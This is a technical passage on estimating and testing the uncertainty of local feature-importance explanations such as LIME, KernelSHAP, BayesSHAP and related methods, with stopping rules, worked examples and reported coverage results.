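EAGLE, a framework presented in *Stable and Uncertainty Aware Local Post Hoc Explanations Using Active Learning*, selects perturbations by their expected information gain, which is how much a query should reduce the uncertainty about the importances. Its explanations were highly stable in comparison with those of BayesLIME with focused sampling. For BayesLIME's regression with a known error level, the gain from querying $z$ is

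$$\tfrac12\log\!\big(1+\pi_x(z)\,z^\top Vz\big).$$

This includes the kernel weight, so most of the queries no longer go to distant perturbations. But it can still change the target value. In the two-feature model, a rule that always picked the largest gain would almost stop querying the empty coalition, and the importances would move to 0.6 and 0.4. Checking stability across runs cannot reveal this shift, because every run would move in the same direction.

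### When has KernelSHAP converged?

Perturbations-to-go requires the user to choose a width in the units of the black box's output. Covert and Lee avoid this by comparing the standard errors with the spread of the importances. Their rule stops KernelSHAP when

$$\frac{\max_i \mathrm{SE}_i}{\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i}<t,$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_i$ is the standard error of feature $i$'s importance and $t$ is a small number such as 0.01. At that setting, every 95% interval extends at most about 2% of the spread to each side. Changing the output from probabilities to percentages makes no difference.

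The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the same quantities also give a forecast of the total:

$$\hat N=\frac1{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i \mathrm{SD}_i}{\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation per draw. In the two-feature model, the importances of 0.5 and 0.3 have a spread of 0.2. The original KernelSHAP has a standard deviation of 0.1 per draw, so $t=0.01$ takes 2,500 draws. The unbiased version has a standard deviation of 0.3 and takes 22,500. For a fixed half-width $W$, a user can set $t$ to $W$ divided by 1.96 times the spread.

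Covert and Lee checked the forecasts on census data with $t=0.005$. The forecasts were too high at first, then became more accurate as samples accumulated. One likely reason is that the formula uses the largest of several noisy standard deviations, which tends to be an overestimate. For the original KernelSHAP, the standard deviations come from few batches, and the formula squares them, which doubles their relative error. With 20 batches, a forecast could easily be a third too high or too low.

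The rule can fail when all features are equally important. If we change the two-feature model so that each feature adds 0.3 on its own, both Shapley values are 0.4 and the true spread is zero. The estimated spread shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so the ratio almost never falls below 0.01, however many samples KernelSHAP draws. Limiting the total number of samples or using a fixed width solves this.

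The rule can also stop too early. If the first few batches happen to agree, the estimated standard error is close to zero, so the explainer should complete a minimum number of batches before applying the rule. The R package shapr already uses a rule of this type. According to its CRAN manual, it works in rounds by default when there are more than five features. It samples some coalitions, estimates the variance of the Shapley values with a bootstrap, and continues if the variance is still too large.

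### Stopping when LIME selects the same features

Users often only want to know which features belong on a short list. LIME makes this list with the lasso, which adds features one at a time. At each step it picks the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate does not yet explain. If a new run reverses a near-tie, all later choices may change.

S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, tests each choice before accepting it. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the average products of the unexplained output with the two leading candidates, which determine their correlations with it, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the difference between the two products for a single perturbation. S-LIME accepts the leading candidate if

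$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>1.645\sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{n}},$$

where 1.645 corresponds to a 95% chance that a fresh run of $n$ perturbations would put the two candidates in the same order. The 2 appears because both the current run and the fresh one contain sampling error.

If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many perturbations would make the observed difference significant. For example, suppose that 1,000 perturbations give a difference of only 0.8 times the square root in the formula. The required number is then

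$$1{,}000\times\left(\frac{1.645}{0.8}\right)^2\approx4{,}230.$$

S-LIME adds perturbations until it reaches this number, then restarts the selection. It also needs an upper limit because the two candidates may be exactly tied. Once it reaches that limit, it completes the selection without testing.

On the breast-cancer example from the first section, Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each and compared the features selected in each run, scoring identical sets as 1. LIME scored 0.61 for the top feature and 0.59 for the top five, while S-LIME scored 1.0 and 0.85. The difference was larger for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, which LIME treats as 600 features. For two patients, LIME's top-five lists scored 0.26 and 0.18, while S-LIME's scored 1.0 and 0.78. At LIME's scores, a typical pair of runs shared only one or two of the five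 features.

LIME used 1,000 perturbations throughout these comparisons, whereas S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer data and 100,000 for the sepsis data. The comparisons show that the test finds the cases that need more perturbations, but LIME might have done equally well with as many perturbations as S-LIME.

The 95% applies to each choice separately. If five choices each only just pass the test and are roughly independent, a fresh run has about a 77% chance of making all five again. S-LIME also tests the leading candidate only against the runner-up, although a third could be almost as close. Zhou and colleagues describe a correction for comparing the leader with all the other candidates, but they left it out because they saw no loss of performance without it. The test does not measure how precisely the size of each importance is estimated, so a stable list of features can still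 have wide intervals.

### SHAP@k and the top features

Shapley values allow a similar shortcut, and Kariyappa and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan had a practical reason to look for it. US lenders have to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and a lender who reports four reasons doesn't need precise importances for the other features.

The simplest approach is to keep sampling until every feature's interval has a total width of at most $\varepsilon$, and then report the $k$ features with the highest estimates. SHAP@k stops earlier. It splits the features into the current top $k$ and the rest, finds the lowest lower limit in the top group and the highest upper limit among the rest, and stops when

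$$\text{highest upper limit among the rest}-\text{lowest lower limit in the top group}\le\varepsilon.$$

If all the intervals contain their Shapley values, no listed feature has a Shapley value more than $\varepsilon$ below the true $k$-th highest. This tolerance also lets the rule stop when two features are tied.

To find the more important feature in the two-feature model, we can average over random orders with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and a 5% error probability split between the two features. Making both intervals narrow enough takes about 500 orders, but the intervals around 0.5 and 0.3 stop overlapping after about five. Five orders are too few for a normal approximation, so SHAP@k collects a minimum number of samples for every feature before applying the rule.

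Kariyappa and colleagues also change how the explainer distributes its samples. The next samples go to the feature with the lowest lower limit in the top group and the feature with the highest upper limit among the rest, because only those two affect the stopping rule at that moment. This works for SamplingSHAP, which averages over random orders and can estimate each feature's importance separately. KernelSHAP estimates all the importances in one regression, so it can use the new stopping rule but not the targeted sampling.

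They compared the methods on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, looking for the top four features with $\varepsilon=0.005$ and an error probability of one in a million. The table shows the average number of queries per explanation. The experiment replaced removed features with values from a single reference applicant, so exact Shapley values would take one query per coalition. The last column gives the number of coalitions.

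| Dataset (features) | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP@k | SamplingSHAP | SamplingSHAP@k | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit (11) | 6,883 | 5,593 | 10,501 | 3,184 | 2,048 |
| UCI Credit (15) | 34,336 | 7,275 | 53,460 | 14,485 | 32,768 |
| HELOC (23) | 59,230 | 12,986 | 95,641 | 9,221 | 8.4 million |
| German Credit (61) | 221,114 | 27,632 | 397,607 | 27,982 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The new rule reduces queries most for German Credit, by a factor of 8 for KernelSHAP and 14 for SamplingSHAP. However, all four methods needed more queries than the exact calculation with 11 features, as did the two standard methods with 15. A user with a single reference input and about a dozen features is better off querying every coalition.

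A method that uses more queries can still finish sooner. On the UCI data, SamplingSHAP@k used twice as many queries as KernelSHAP@k but took 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.73 for KernelSHAP@k, because it computes averages instead of solving regressions. The small networks in the experiment return predictions almost instantly, so the number of queries would matter more with a slow black box.

Many of the queries are needed because the error probability is very strict. For 61 features, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 5.65 and requires about eight times as many samples for the same width. The guarantee is also less exact than stated, because it relies on the normal approximation far out in the tails, where the approximation is least accurate. The method makes no allowance for checking the stopping rule repeatedly, and each check is another chance to stop too early by luck. A lender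 who would accept a 1% error rate still has a large safety margin, but a user who sets the error probability to 5% from the start has much less.

SHAP@k doesn't guarantee the order of the features within the list. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest running it for the top one, the top two and so on up to $k$. This would establish the order but need more queries, and they did not test it.

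## How often do the intervals contain the true importance, and why do they miss?

Coverage depends on the method, on the black box's outputs and on what the test uses as the true value. Slack and colleagues compared their 95% intervals with much longer runs of the same methods and found coverage between 88% and 98%. Brom and Weigang compared 90% intervals with exact Shapley values in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, posted in December 2026. Unbiased KernelSHAP was calibrated on the black box's full-precision outputs. On outputs rounded to two decimals, its coverage fell to about 60%, and BayesSHAP's intervals contained only about a third of the exact values.

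### Running a coverage test

A coverage test usually counts how many intervals contain the true importance across many inputs. The true importance can come from querying every coalition, from a very long run of the same explainer, or from an artificial function whose importances we can calculate. A long run uses the same kernel, penalty and other settings as the run being tested, so comparing the two can't reveal an error that those settings cause.

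Measured coverage has its own margin of error. If 95 out of 100 independent intervals contain their true values, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the coverage runs from 88.7% to 98.4%. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020), which divides a regression's explained variance among its features, reports such an interval with its coverage rates. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent intervals. Intervals from the same explanation are not independent because they come from the same perturbations, so twenty intervals for one photograph provide less evidence than one interval for each of twenty photographs.

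Published tests differ in all of these choices. *Which LIME should I trust?* notes that LIME research has no standard evaluation practice, and that authors often choose metrics that confirm their own claims.

### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP against their own long runs

Slack and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and used the importances from 10,000 perturbations as the true values. They explained random forests for the two tabular datasets, a small neural network for MNIST and VGG16 for ImageNet. They divided each image into 20 patches. The table gives the percentage of intervals that contained the true value.

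| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5 | 87.9 |
| German Credit | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet: corn | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet: broccoli | 91.4 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet: French bulldog | 94.8 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet: scuba diver | 92.4 | 94.6 |
| MNIST: 1 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| MNIST: 2 | 95.8 | 97.4 |
| MNIST: 3 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| MNIST: 4 | 97.2 | 90.1 |
| MNIST: 5 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| MNIST: 6 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
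| MNIST: 7 | 95.7 | 95.3 |

In most rows of Slack and colleagues' table, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contain the true importance close to 95% of the time. BayesSHAP's coverage averages 95.7% on MNIST but only 90.5% on the other six datasets. On COMPAS, 12.1% of its intervals miss, more than twice the expected 5%. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, those intervals would have to be about 26% wider to reach 95% coverage. Slack and colleagues call both methods well calibrated, which is fair for BayesLIME but overstates how well BayesSHAP does. They also give BayesSHAP's lowest coverage as 89.2% in the text, but their table shows 87.9% for COMPAS.

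Some of the variation between rows is chance. BayesLIME's coverage for the digit 4 is 97.2% here but 95.7% in the paper's test of different priors, with the weakest prior, which was almost the same as the one used here. For broccoli, 100 photographs with 20 patches each would give 2,000 intervals. The standard error of the coverage would be half a percentage point if the intervals were all independent, and 2.2 points if the 20 intervals for each photograph always hit or missed together. BayesLIME's 91.4% is clearly too low in the first case but could be due to chance in the second.

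The long run gives a reasonable reference value for testing BayesLIME's intervals, because LIME's target is the coefficient it would reach with unlimited perturbations. The long run uses 100 times as many perturbations as the short run, so its sampling error is only about a tenth as large. But the test doesn't measure how well LIME's linear model fits the black box, so an interval can contain the target and still describe the black box badly.

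A long BayesSHAP run only approximates the exact Shapley values, and the size of the error depends on whether the explainer uses the Shapley kernel to weight coalitions or to draw them. Suppose a model has ten features and the explainer draws coalitions uniformly, then weights them by the kernel. After 10,000 draws, the prior still shrinks the differences between importances by about 10%, and the test would use these values as the true importances. Drawing coalitions in proportion to the kernel avoids nearly all of this error.

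### A test against exact Shapley values

Brom and Weigang avoided the problem by explaining decisions about very short texts. Their black box was Laya, an open-weight model that assigns a request, such as "notify me about the events in my calendar", to one of five options. They split each request into at most eight units, single words where possible, and queried Laya with every combination of units kept or deleted. This takes at most 256 queries and gives the exact Shapley values. They measured importances in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the option that Laya chose for the full text.

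They were also interested in Jev, a similar model available only through an online interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals. Nobody outside the company can calculate Jev's exact Shapley values, so they rounded Laya's outputs in the same way and calculated 90% intervals from the rounded numbers. An interval counted as correct if it contained the Shapley value calculated from the unrounded outputs. They checked one unit in each of 1,000 requests per language, which avoids the problem of dependent intervals.

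| Method | Outputs | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | unrounded | 90.8% (five units), 89.6% (eight units) |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | rounded | 59.2% (Portuguese), 63.2% (English) |
| BayesSHAP, in probabilities | rounded | 30.7%, 33.3% |
| BayesSHAP, in log-odds | rounded | 24.2%, 22.8% |
| New Bayesian model | rounded | 63.8% (Portuguese), 71.8% (English) |

The last row shows Brom and Weigang's new Bayesian model. Its surrogate has a term for every pair of units, and it treats a rounded output as a range instead of an exact number. Before looking at the test requests, they required the lower confidence limit for its coverage to be at least 85%. The model did not meet this requirement, but it still covered the exact values more often than BayesSHAP in both languages and more often than KernelSHAP in English. The difference from KernelSHAP in Portuguese was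 not quite statistically significant.

The unrounded results are good evidence that Covert and Lee's standard errors for unbiased KernelSHAP work as intended. But the setting was easy, because KernelSHAP used 514 queries (256 pairs of coalitions plus the empty and full texts), while querying every coalition took a median of 64.

The rounded and unrounded KernelSHAP results come from different groups of requests, so comparing them does not exactly isolate the effect of rounding. Still, a difference of about 30 percentage points is too large to attribute to the choice of requests without some other reason.

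Brom and Weigang give no result for BayesSHAP on unrounded outputs, so the same comparison can't be made for it. They also don't state the prior, kernel weights or number of draws they used. BayesSHAP's coverage of about 30% could come from rounding, the method or the settings, and the test can't separate these causes. Its importances still had some use. When Brom and Weigang deleted units in order of importance, the exact Shapley order lowered the model's support for its decision detectably faster than BayesSHAP's order in only three of six comparisons.

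### What rounding does to an interval

Rounding changes a probability by at most 0.005, but the effect on the log-odds depends on the probability. A reported 0.50 means the log-odds are between −0.02 and 0.02. A reported 0.99 means they are between 4.2 and 5.3, and a reported 1.00 means only that they are above 5.3. If deleting one word lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.996, the log-odds fall from 9.2 to 5.5. Both probabilities are reported as 1.00, so the word appears to have no effect. In Portuguese, 84% of the requests had at least one unit that could be deleted without changing the reported probability of 1.00.

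The standard error doesn't include the error from rounding, because a given coalition gets the same rounded output every time it is queried. With more draws, KernelSHAP's interval shrinks around the Shapley value of the rounded outputs, which may be far from the Shapley value of the unrounded ones.

Brom and Weigang's Bayesian model does allow for rounding, so its failure needs a further explanation. They tested it on simulated data in stages:

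- When the true effects came from the model's own prior, coverage was 90.3%, or 88.3% if half of the coalitions read 1.00.
- When the true effects resembled those of real requests but the surrogate could still fit them perfectly, coverage fell to 81%.
- Among those cases, it was only 72% to 74% when the full text read 1.00.

The first result rules out a simple programming error. The drop to 81% occurs without any misfit, so the prior must contribute to it. Where the rounded outputs contain little information, the prior largely determines the interval's position, so a prior that does not match the real effects puts the interval in the wrong place.

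Rounding is a less convincing explanation for the misses on the probability scale. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, and rounding changes each output by at most 0.005, so it can change a Shapley value by at most 0.01. Yet BayesSHAP missed about two-thirds of the values on this scale. Either its intervals were extremely narrow, which can happen when nearly every output rounds to 1.00, or something other than rounding caused many of the misses.

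For Jev itself, Brom and Weigang relied instead on what they could prove from the rounded outputs without a statistical model. In 60% to 70% of decisions, they could prove for at least one unit that deleting it would lower the log-odds of the decision. They could identify the most important unit, as measured by deletion, in only 17% to 21% of decisions. They acknowledge that extending the coverage results from Laya to Jev assumes that rounding causes the failure, rather than something particular to the model.

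### Misfit is not random noise

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP treat the surrogate model's misfit to the black box as random noise, so their intervals can be too wide or too narrow, depending on how the explainer selects coalitions.

In the two-feature model, the Shapley values are exact once we have queried both single-feature coalitions, but the surrogate is still off by 0.1 on each of those outputs. To exclude the effect of the prior, we can remove the penalty from BayesSHAP and require the importances to add up to 0.8. The interval is then 0.50 ± 0.14 if each single-feature coalition appears twice in four draws, and 0.50 ± 0.02 if each appears fifty times. The estimate is exact in both cases, but the regression treats the gaps of 0.1 as random noise.

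If the draws are random and few, the same intervals are too narrow on average. With four draws, one run in eight gives a zero-width interval in the wrong place, as happened with random feature orders. We can calculate the coverage of the 95% intervals exactly:

| Random draws | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 4 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 89.1% |
| 20 | 95.9% |
| 100 | 94.3% |

Coverage doesn't rise steadily, because only a few estimates can occur with two possible coalitions, and one more or one fewer of them may fall inside the limits. A larger model has many more possible estimates, but it needs more draws before the residuals reliably indicate the misfit.

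Misfit causes a different kind of miss when the user wants to know a property of the black box that the surrogate does not describe. With an intercept and 4,000 evenly divided queries, BayesLIME gives feature 1 an importance of 0.500 ± 0.003. But deleting feature 1 from the full input lowers the output by 0.6, far outside this interval. The surrogate's prediction intervals of about ±0.1 still contain all four outputs, so a method can cover every output while missing the effect of removing a feature.

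Brom and Weigang found this pattern in real data. They fitted their Bayesian model to 256 random coalitions, and its 90% intervals contained 92.1% and 89.4% of the outputs for coalitions not used in the fit. Its intervals for the effect of deleting a unit from the full text had coverage of only 48.5% and 58.5%. This is direct evidence that interval methods of this type can fail without rounding, although the test was of their model and not BayesSHAP. The explanation is probably the same as in the two-feature model. Good coverage over all coalitions doesn't prevent large errors at the full text and the few coalitions next to it, which determine the effect of a deletion.

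In *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) ran another test in which misfit counts as an error. Their black box was a formula with two continuous and two categorical features, so they could calculate its slope at any point and use that as the true importance. The explainer could not query the black box and had only a fixed set of inputs and outputs. They adapted BayesLIME to this situation and let it fit curved surrogates as well as straight ones.

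Ahn and colleagues varied the settings and plotted coverage against interval width. BayesLIME's coverage exceeded 80% only when its intervals were impractically wide, and the coverage of ordinary regression intervals levelled off at about the same point. Bootstrap intervals, made by refitting the surrogate to random parts of the nearby data, kept gaining coverage as they widened. Ahn and colleagues attribute this partly to the bootstrap intervals not being centred on the estimate, which lets them extend further on the side where the error lies. The regression intervals had the best coverage with flexible surrogates, which left few data points for estimating the noise.

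This result does not contradict Slack and colleagues' table, because the two tests have different targets. LIME's coefficient does not describe the slope at a single point, and, as Ahn and colleagues point out, BayesLIME was designed for a black box that it can query freely. Their test still shows that BayesLIME's interval is a poor guide to the black box's local slope when nearby data are limited.

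### When uneven kernel weights make intervals too narrow

BayesLIME assumes that misfit is smallest near the explained input. If the misfit is instead about equally large everywhere, a narrow kernel can make the intervals much too narrow.

Take the kernel from our earlier example, which cuts a perturbation's weight to a quarter for each removed feature, and suppose the misfit behaves like independent noise of equal size everywhere. For a surrogate with an intercept and many perturbations, the ratio of the actual variance of an importance to the variance that BayesLIME reports is

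$$0.64\times1.36^{\,d-1},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. With two features the ratio is 0.87, so the intervals are slightly too wide. With five it is 2.2, and 95% intervals cover the target value about 81% of the time. With ten it is 10.2, and coverage falls to 46%.

This calculation is not a measurement, and it evidently does not describe Slack and colleagues' experiments, where BayesLIME's coverage stayed near 95% for images with 20 patches. The weights in those experiments were probably much more even, so the results give little reassurance to a user with a narrow kernel. GLIME-Binomial's sampling method removes the problem. A formula that combines each squared residual with its squared weight, like the one Mayer and Wüthrich derived for KernelSHAP, would also correct the interval width.

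### When the prior moves the estimate

The prior on the importances can cause misses even if a linear surrogate fits the black box perfectly. Consider a model with ten features whose output is 0.5 if feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for the other nine. Suppose BayesSHAP queries all 1,024 coalitions once and weights them by the Shapley formula, with very large weights for the empty and full coalitions. From the equations for the posterior, we get

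$$\phi_1=0.263\pm0.015,\qquad \phi_2=\dots=\phi_{10}=0.026\pm0.015.$$

None of the ten intervals contains the true importance. The prior reduces the differences between the importances to 9/19 of their true size. The intervals are narrow because the formula for $s^2$ divides by the number of perturbations, 1,024, although the weights of all the partial coalitions add up to only about 5.

The result is much better if BayesSHAP draws 1,022 samples with probability proportional to the kernel and gives each a weight of 1. Feature 1 then gets about 0.498 ± 0.002. The interval still excludes the true value of 0.5, but few users would care about an error of 0.0025. A coverage test counts it as a miss, which is a reason to report the size of the errors along with the coverage.

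Shrinkage may have contributed to BayesSHAP's low coverage in Brom and Weigang's test. With eight units, the prior shrinks the differences by about 1% if the explainer makes 512 draws, each with a weight of 1. If each coalition instead enters once with its weight from the Shapley formula, the prior shrinks them by 53%. Without the settings, we can't tell which figure is closer to the shrinkage in the test. Running BayesSHAP on the unrounded outputs with and without the prior's penalty would show how much shrinkage contributed, and would take little compute for texts this short.

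### How an average can hide failures

A method can reach 95% coverage with some intervals too wide and others too narrow. In the ten-feature example with 1,022 draws, coverage is 90% because nine of the ten intervals contain their true values, but the interval that misses is the one for the only feature the model uses.

Interactions can have a similar effect without any prior. Suppose a model has three features. Features 1 and 2 together add 0.6 if both are present and nothing otherwise, and feature 3 always adds 0.3. All three Shapley values are 0.3. The linear surrogate has no error on the coalition {3}, but on {1} it predicts 0.3 while the black box returns 0. BayesSHAP combines the errors on all coalitions into a single $s^2$, so it gives the three features intervals of equal width. But the importances of features 1 and 2 vary more from run to run than that of feature 3, because the sampled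 coalitions affect how the regression splits their joint contribution.

| Feature | Actual standard deviation per draw | Standard deviation BayesSHAP uses | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.346 | 92.0% |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.346 | 92.0% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.346 | 99.4% |

The table assumes many samples drawn in proportion to the kernel, and no penalty. The intervals for the two interacting features miss 8% of the time, and the interval for feature 3 is about 40% wider than necessary. Neither problem is visible in the average coverage, which is 94.5%. Mayer and Wüthrich's formula for the original KernelSHAP gives each feature the correct standard deviation.

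Averaging over inputs can also hide failures. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) uses a feature's Shapley values for a set of existing inputs to derive a range, and proves that the range will contain the feature's Shapley value for a new input with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds only on average over inputs, and the range doesn't depend on the new input's other features. A 95% range could therefore fail for every member of a group that makes up 5% of loan applicants.

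Features with little or no effect can also raise average coverage. A prior centred on zero is accurate for these features, so it improves the intervals that users care about least. *LUCID* (2026), which introduces a different local importance measure, tests its intervals only on inputs where the feature affects the prediction, at four levels from 50% to 95%. Testing several levels is useful because an interval method can be right at one level and wrong at another if the errors do not follow the assumed distribution. For LIME and SHAP, a tester could similarly report coverage separately for the most important features, and for inputs grouped by how well the surrogate fits.

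### Exact Shapley values for larger models

Checking every coalition becomes impractical at about 20 features. For neural networks with more features than that, *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits that are mathematically certain to contain the Shapley value. These limits have no coverage rate because they do not come from a sample, but a tester can use them to judge sample-based intervals.

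The method works on groups of coalitions. Each group consists of all coalitions that include certain features and exclude certain others, with the remaining features left open. For each group, the method calculates a lower limit $\underline\Delta_B$ and an upper limit $\overline\Delta_B$ on what feature $i$ can contribute. It does this by passing ranges of values through the network's layers instead of single numbers. The Shapley value then satisfies

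$$\sum_B\Lambda_B\,\underline\Delta_B\ \le\ \phi_i\ \le\ \sum_B\Lambda_B\,\overline\Delta_B,\qquad \Lambda_B=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

Here $\Lambda_B$ is the total Shapley weight of group $B$, $s$ is the number of features that the group fixes, and $r$ is the number of those it includes. If the limits are too far apart, the method picks a group and a feature it doesn't fix, then splits the group into one half that includes the feature and one that excludes it.

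For feature 1 of the two-feature model, the first group contains the empty coalition and {2}. Feature 1 contributes 0.4 to one and 0.6 to the other, so the tightest possible limits are 0.4 and 0.6. The limits from a real network may be looser at first. Splitting on feature 2 gives two groups, each with a weight of 1/2, and contributions of exactly 0.4 and 0.6, so both limits become 0.5.

The method saves time when the feature's contribution is constant or nearly constant across a large group of coalitions, because it does not have to go through them one by one. For a linear model, it finishes at the first step. In the worst case, it still has to separate every coalition.

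Boetius and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values for a network that recognises MNIST digits, with the image divided into 64 patches. The calculation took 34 seconds, despite there being more than $10^{19}$ coalitions, because very many of them gave the same output. This was partly due to a favourable image and the choice of a blank background for missing patches. On tabular datasets, where missing features took values from 100 reference records, the method found exact values for up to 25 features, with a median time of 316 seconds for the 25-feature dataset. It ran out of time or memory on larger datasets, but often still gave tight limits. For a dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to find the Shapley values to within 10% of the network's output. It found no useful limits for three other datasets with fewer than 60 features.

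Comparing several estimators with the exact values showed that KernelSHAP had a larger average error than LeverageSHAP, a newer method that chooses its coalitions differently. The tree-based regression-adjusted estimator was accurate on some networks and inaccurate on others. These comparisons didn't test the coverage of intervals, but the same exact values could be used to do so.

A coverage test can use proven lower and upper limits on the Shapley values instead of the exact values. An interval contains the Shapley value if it contains both limits, and misses it if it does not overlap the range between them. Counting the remaining, undecided intervals first as misses and then as hits gives a lower and an upper limit for the coverage. With 25 features and about five minutes per explanation, a test on 100 inputs would take around nine hours on one graphics processor. The test could only use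 inputs the method can handle, which may be the ones where the network behaves most simply.

Verified SHAP needs the network's weights, so researchers can use it to check an interval method in the laboratory, but an auditor who sees only outputs still needs an interval method. For tree-based models, faster methods already compute exact SHAP values. Slack and colleagues used random forests as the black boxes for COMPAS and German Credit, so a tester could repeat BayesSHAP's two tabular tests with exact values instead of long runs, as long as both calculations treat absent features the same way.

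## What if the trained model itself is uncertain?

The intervals described so far treat the trained model as fixed, which suits an auditor of that model but not a researcher who wants to know what predicts default in general. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) call the first task model auditing and the second scientific inquiry. For scientific inquiry, the target value is a feature's importance in the best possible model, which the researcher doesn't have.

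### Exact importances that change with retraining

Suppose a lender's model uses two yes-or-no features, owning a home and having savings. It adds 0.4 to an applicant's score for the home and 0.2 for the savings. For an applicant with both, compared with a reference applicant who has neither, KernelSHAP returns exactly 0.4 and 0.2, because the model adds the two contributions.

The lender then retrains on other customers, and the new model adds 0.2 for the home and 0.4 for the savings. KernelSHAP returns exactly those values. Both runs have zero sampling error, so their sampling intervals would have zero width, yet the ranking has reversed. If nearly all customers have either both a home and savings or neither, the two models give nearly everyone the same score, so we can't use their accuracy to decide which importances are right.

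The disagreement arises because LIME and SHAP query the model on altered copies of the input, such as a homeowner without savings. The training data contain few such people, so equally accurate models can differ a lot on them. The version of SHAP that fills in absent features with values that are likely given the kept ones mostly avoids these inputs. It would give the home and the savings about equal importance under both models.

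For a linear model, the version of the Shapley value that ignores this dependence is $\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient and $\bar x_i$ is the feature's average over the reference inputs. Any error in the coefficient therefore causes a proportional error in the importance. Marx and colleagues' main simulation has three features with a variance of 1, and the first two have a correlation of 0.99. With 100 training records and a noise variance of 1, ordinary regression estimates the first coefficient with a standard error of about 0.71, but the sum of the first two with a standard error of only 0.10. The data are enough to estimate the pair's combined contribution but not how to divide it between the two features, and querying more coalitions would not improve that division.

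### Refitting the model many times

The most direct way to measure this uncertainty is to train many models and explain each one. The bootstrap does this by drawing a new training set from the old one, with replacement, before each fit.

In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a cancer classifier on three different splits of a small genetic dataset. All three models classified the test patients perfectly, but their SHAP values put different genes in the top three, which a single fit would not have revealed.

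Their method refits the model on each bootstrap sample and calculates SHAP values for the records that the sample left out. It adds up the absolute SHAP values of each feature and scores the feature as

$$(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s},$$

where $P_0$ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, $m$ is the median of the nonzero totals and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50 if it is never zero. One with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores only 24.

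Xiang and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with 600 records and 1,000 features, of which ten mattered. The score ranked eight of those ten in its top 12, whether they used 1,000 refits or ten refits. According to their table, a single SHAP run ranked five of them in its top 12 and put the strongest feature 669th.

The score ranks features across a whole dataset and doesn't give an interval for a single prediction. The same refits could produce such an interval, but ten would be too few. A bootstrap sample leaves out any given record about 37% of the time, so ten refits give each record three or four out-of-sample SHAP values on average, and about 1% of records get none.

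To justify using few refits, Xiang and colleagues give a proof that the totals are approximately normal. The proof assumes that the SHAP values of different records are independent, but all the values in one run come from the same model. When a refit leaves a feature out, every record's SHAP value for that feature is zero. This evidently happened in the simulation, where one of the ten real features had a total of exactly zero in 37% of the 1,000 runs.

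The spread between refits also includes sampling error if the explainer doesn't calculate each importance exactly. For an unbiased explainer, the two parts add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\phi_i(f)\big)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{SE}_i(f)^2\big].$$

The first term is the variance of the exact importance across models $f$, and the second is the average squared standard error within a model. Suppose retraining produces each of the lender's two models half the time, so the importance of owning a home has a standard deviation of 0.1 between models. A standard error of 0.03 within each model would raise the total standard deviation only to 0.104. Extra queries would barely reduce that total, so it would be better to use the computing time to train more models.

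Some methods draw subsamples without replacement instead of bootstrap samples, and the subsample size affects the width of the interval. If each refit uses a share $c$ of the records, the spread of a sample average across subsamples is $\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$ times its true standard error. Half-size subsamples therefore give the right width, but 90% subsamples give intervals only a third as wide as they should be. Regression coefficients behave roughly the same way in large samples.

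An interval of the correct width will still be in the wrong place if every refit has the same bias. Suppose only feature 1 matters in the three-feature simulation, with a coefficient of 1, and the researcher uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. A penalty as strong as the identity matrix in BayesLIME would give the first two features average coefficients of about 0.75 and 0.25. More refits would give the same averages. When Marx and colleagues explained linear models fitted to 100 subsamples, the models consistently gave feature 1 too little importance. Across many simulated datasets, 95% intervals from repeated refitting contained the true importance only 51% of the time.

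### Three intervals with guarantees

Marx and colleagues propose three alternatives, all of which aim to capture a feature's importance in $f^*$, the model with the lowest expected loss among those the researcher will consider. If that set includes the true relation between features and outcome, and the loss rewards accurate probabilities, $f^*$ is the true relation. Otherwise, it is the best available approximation.

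The frequentist interval starts from every model whose training loss is close to the minimum:

$$\Big\{f:\ L_n(f)\le\min_{f'}L_n(f')+2\epsilon_n\Big\}.$$

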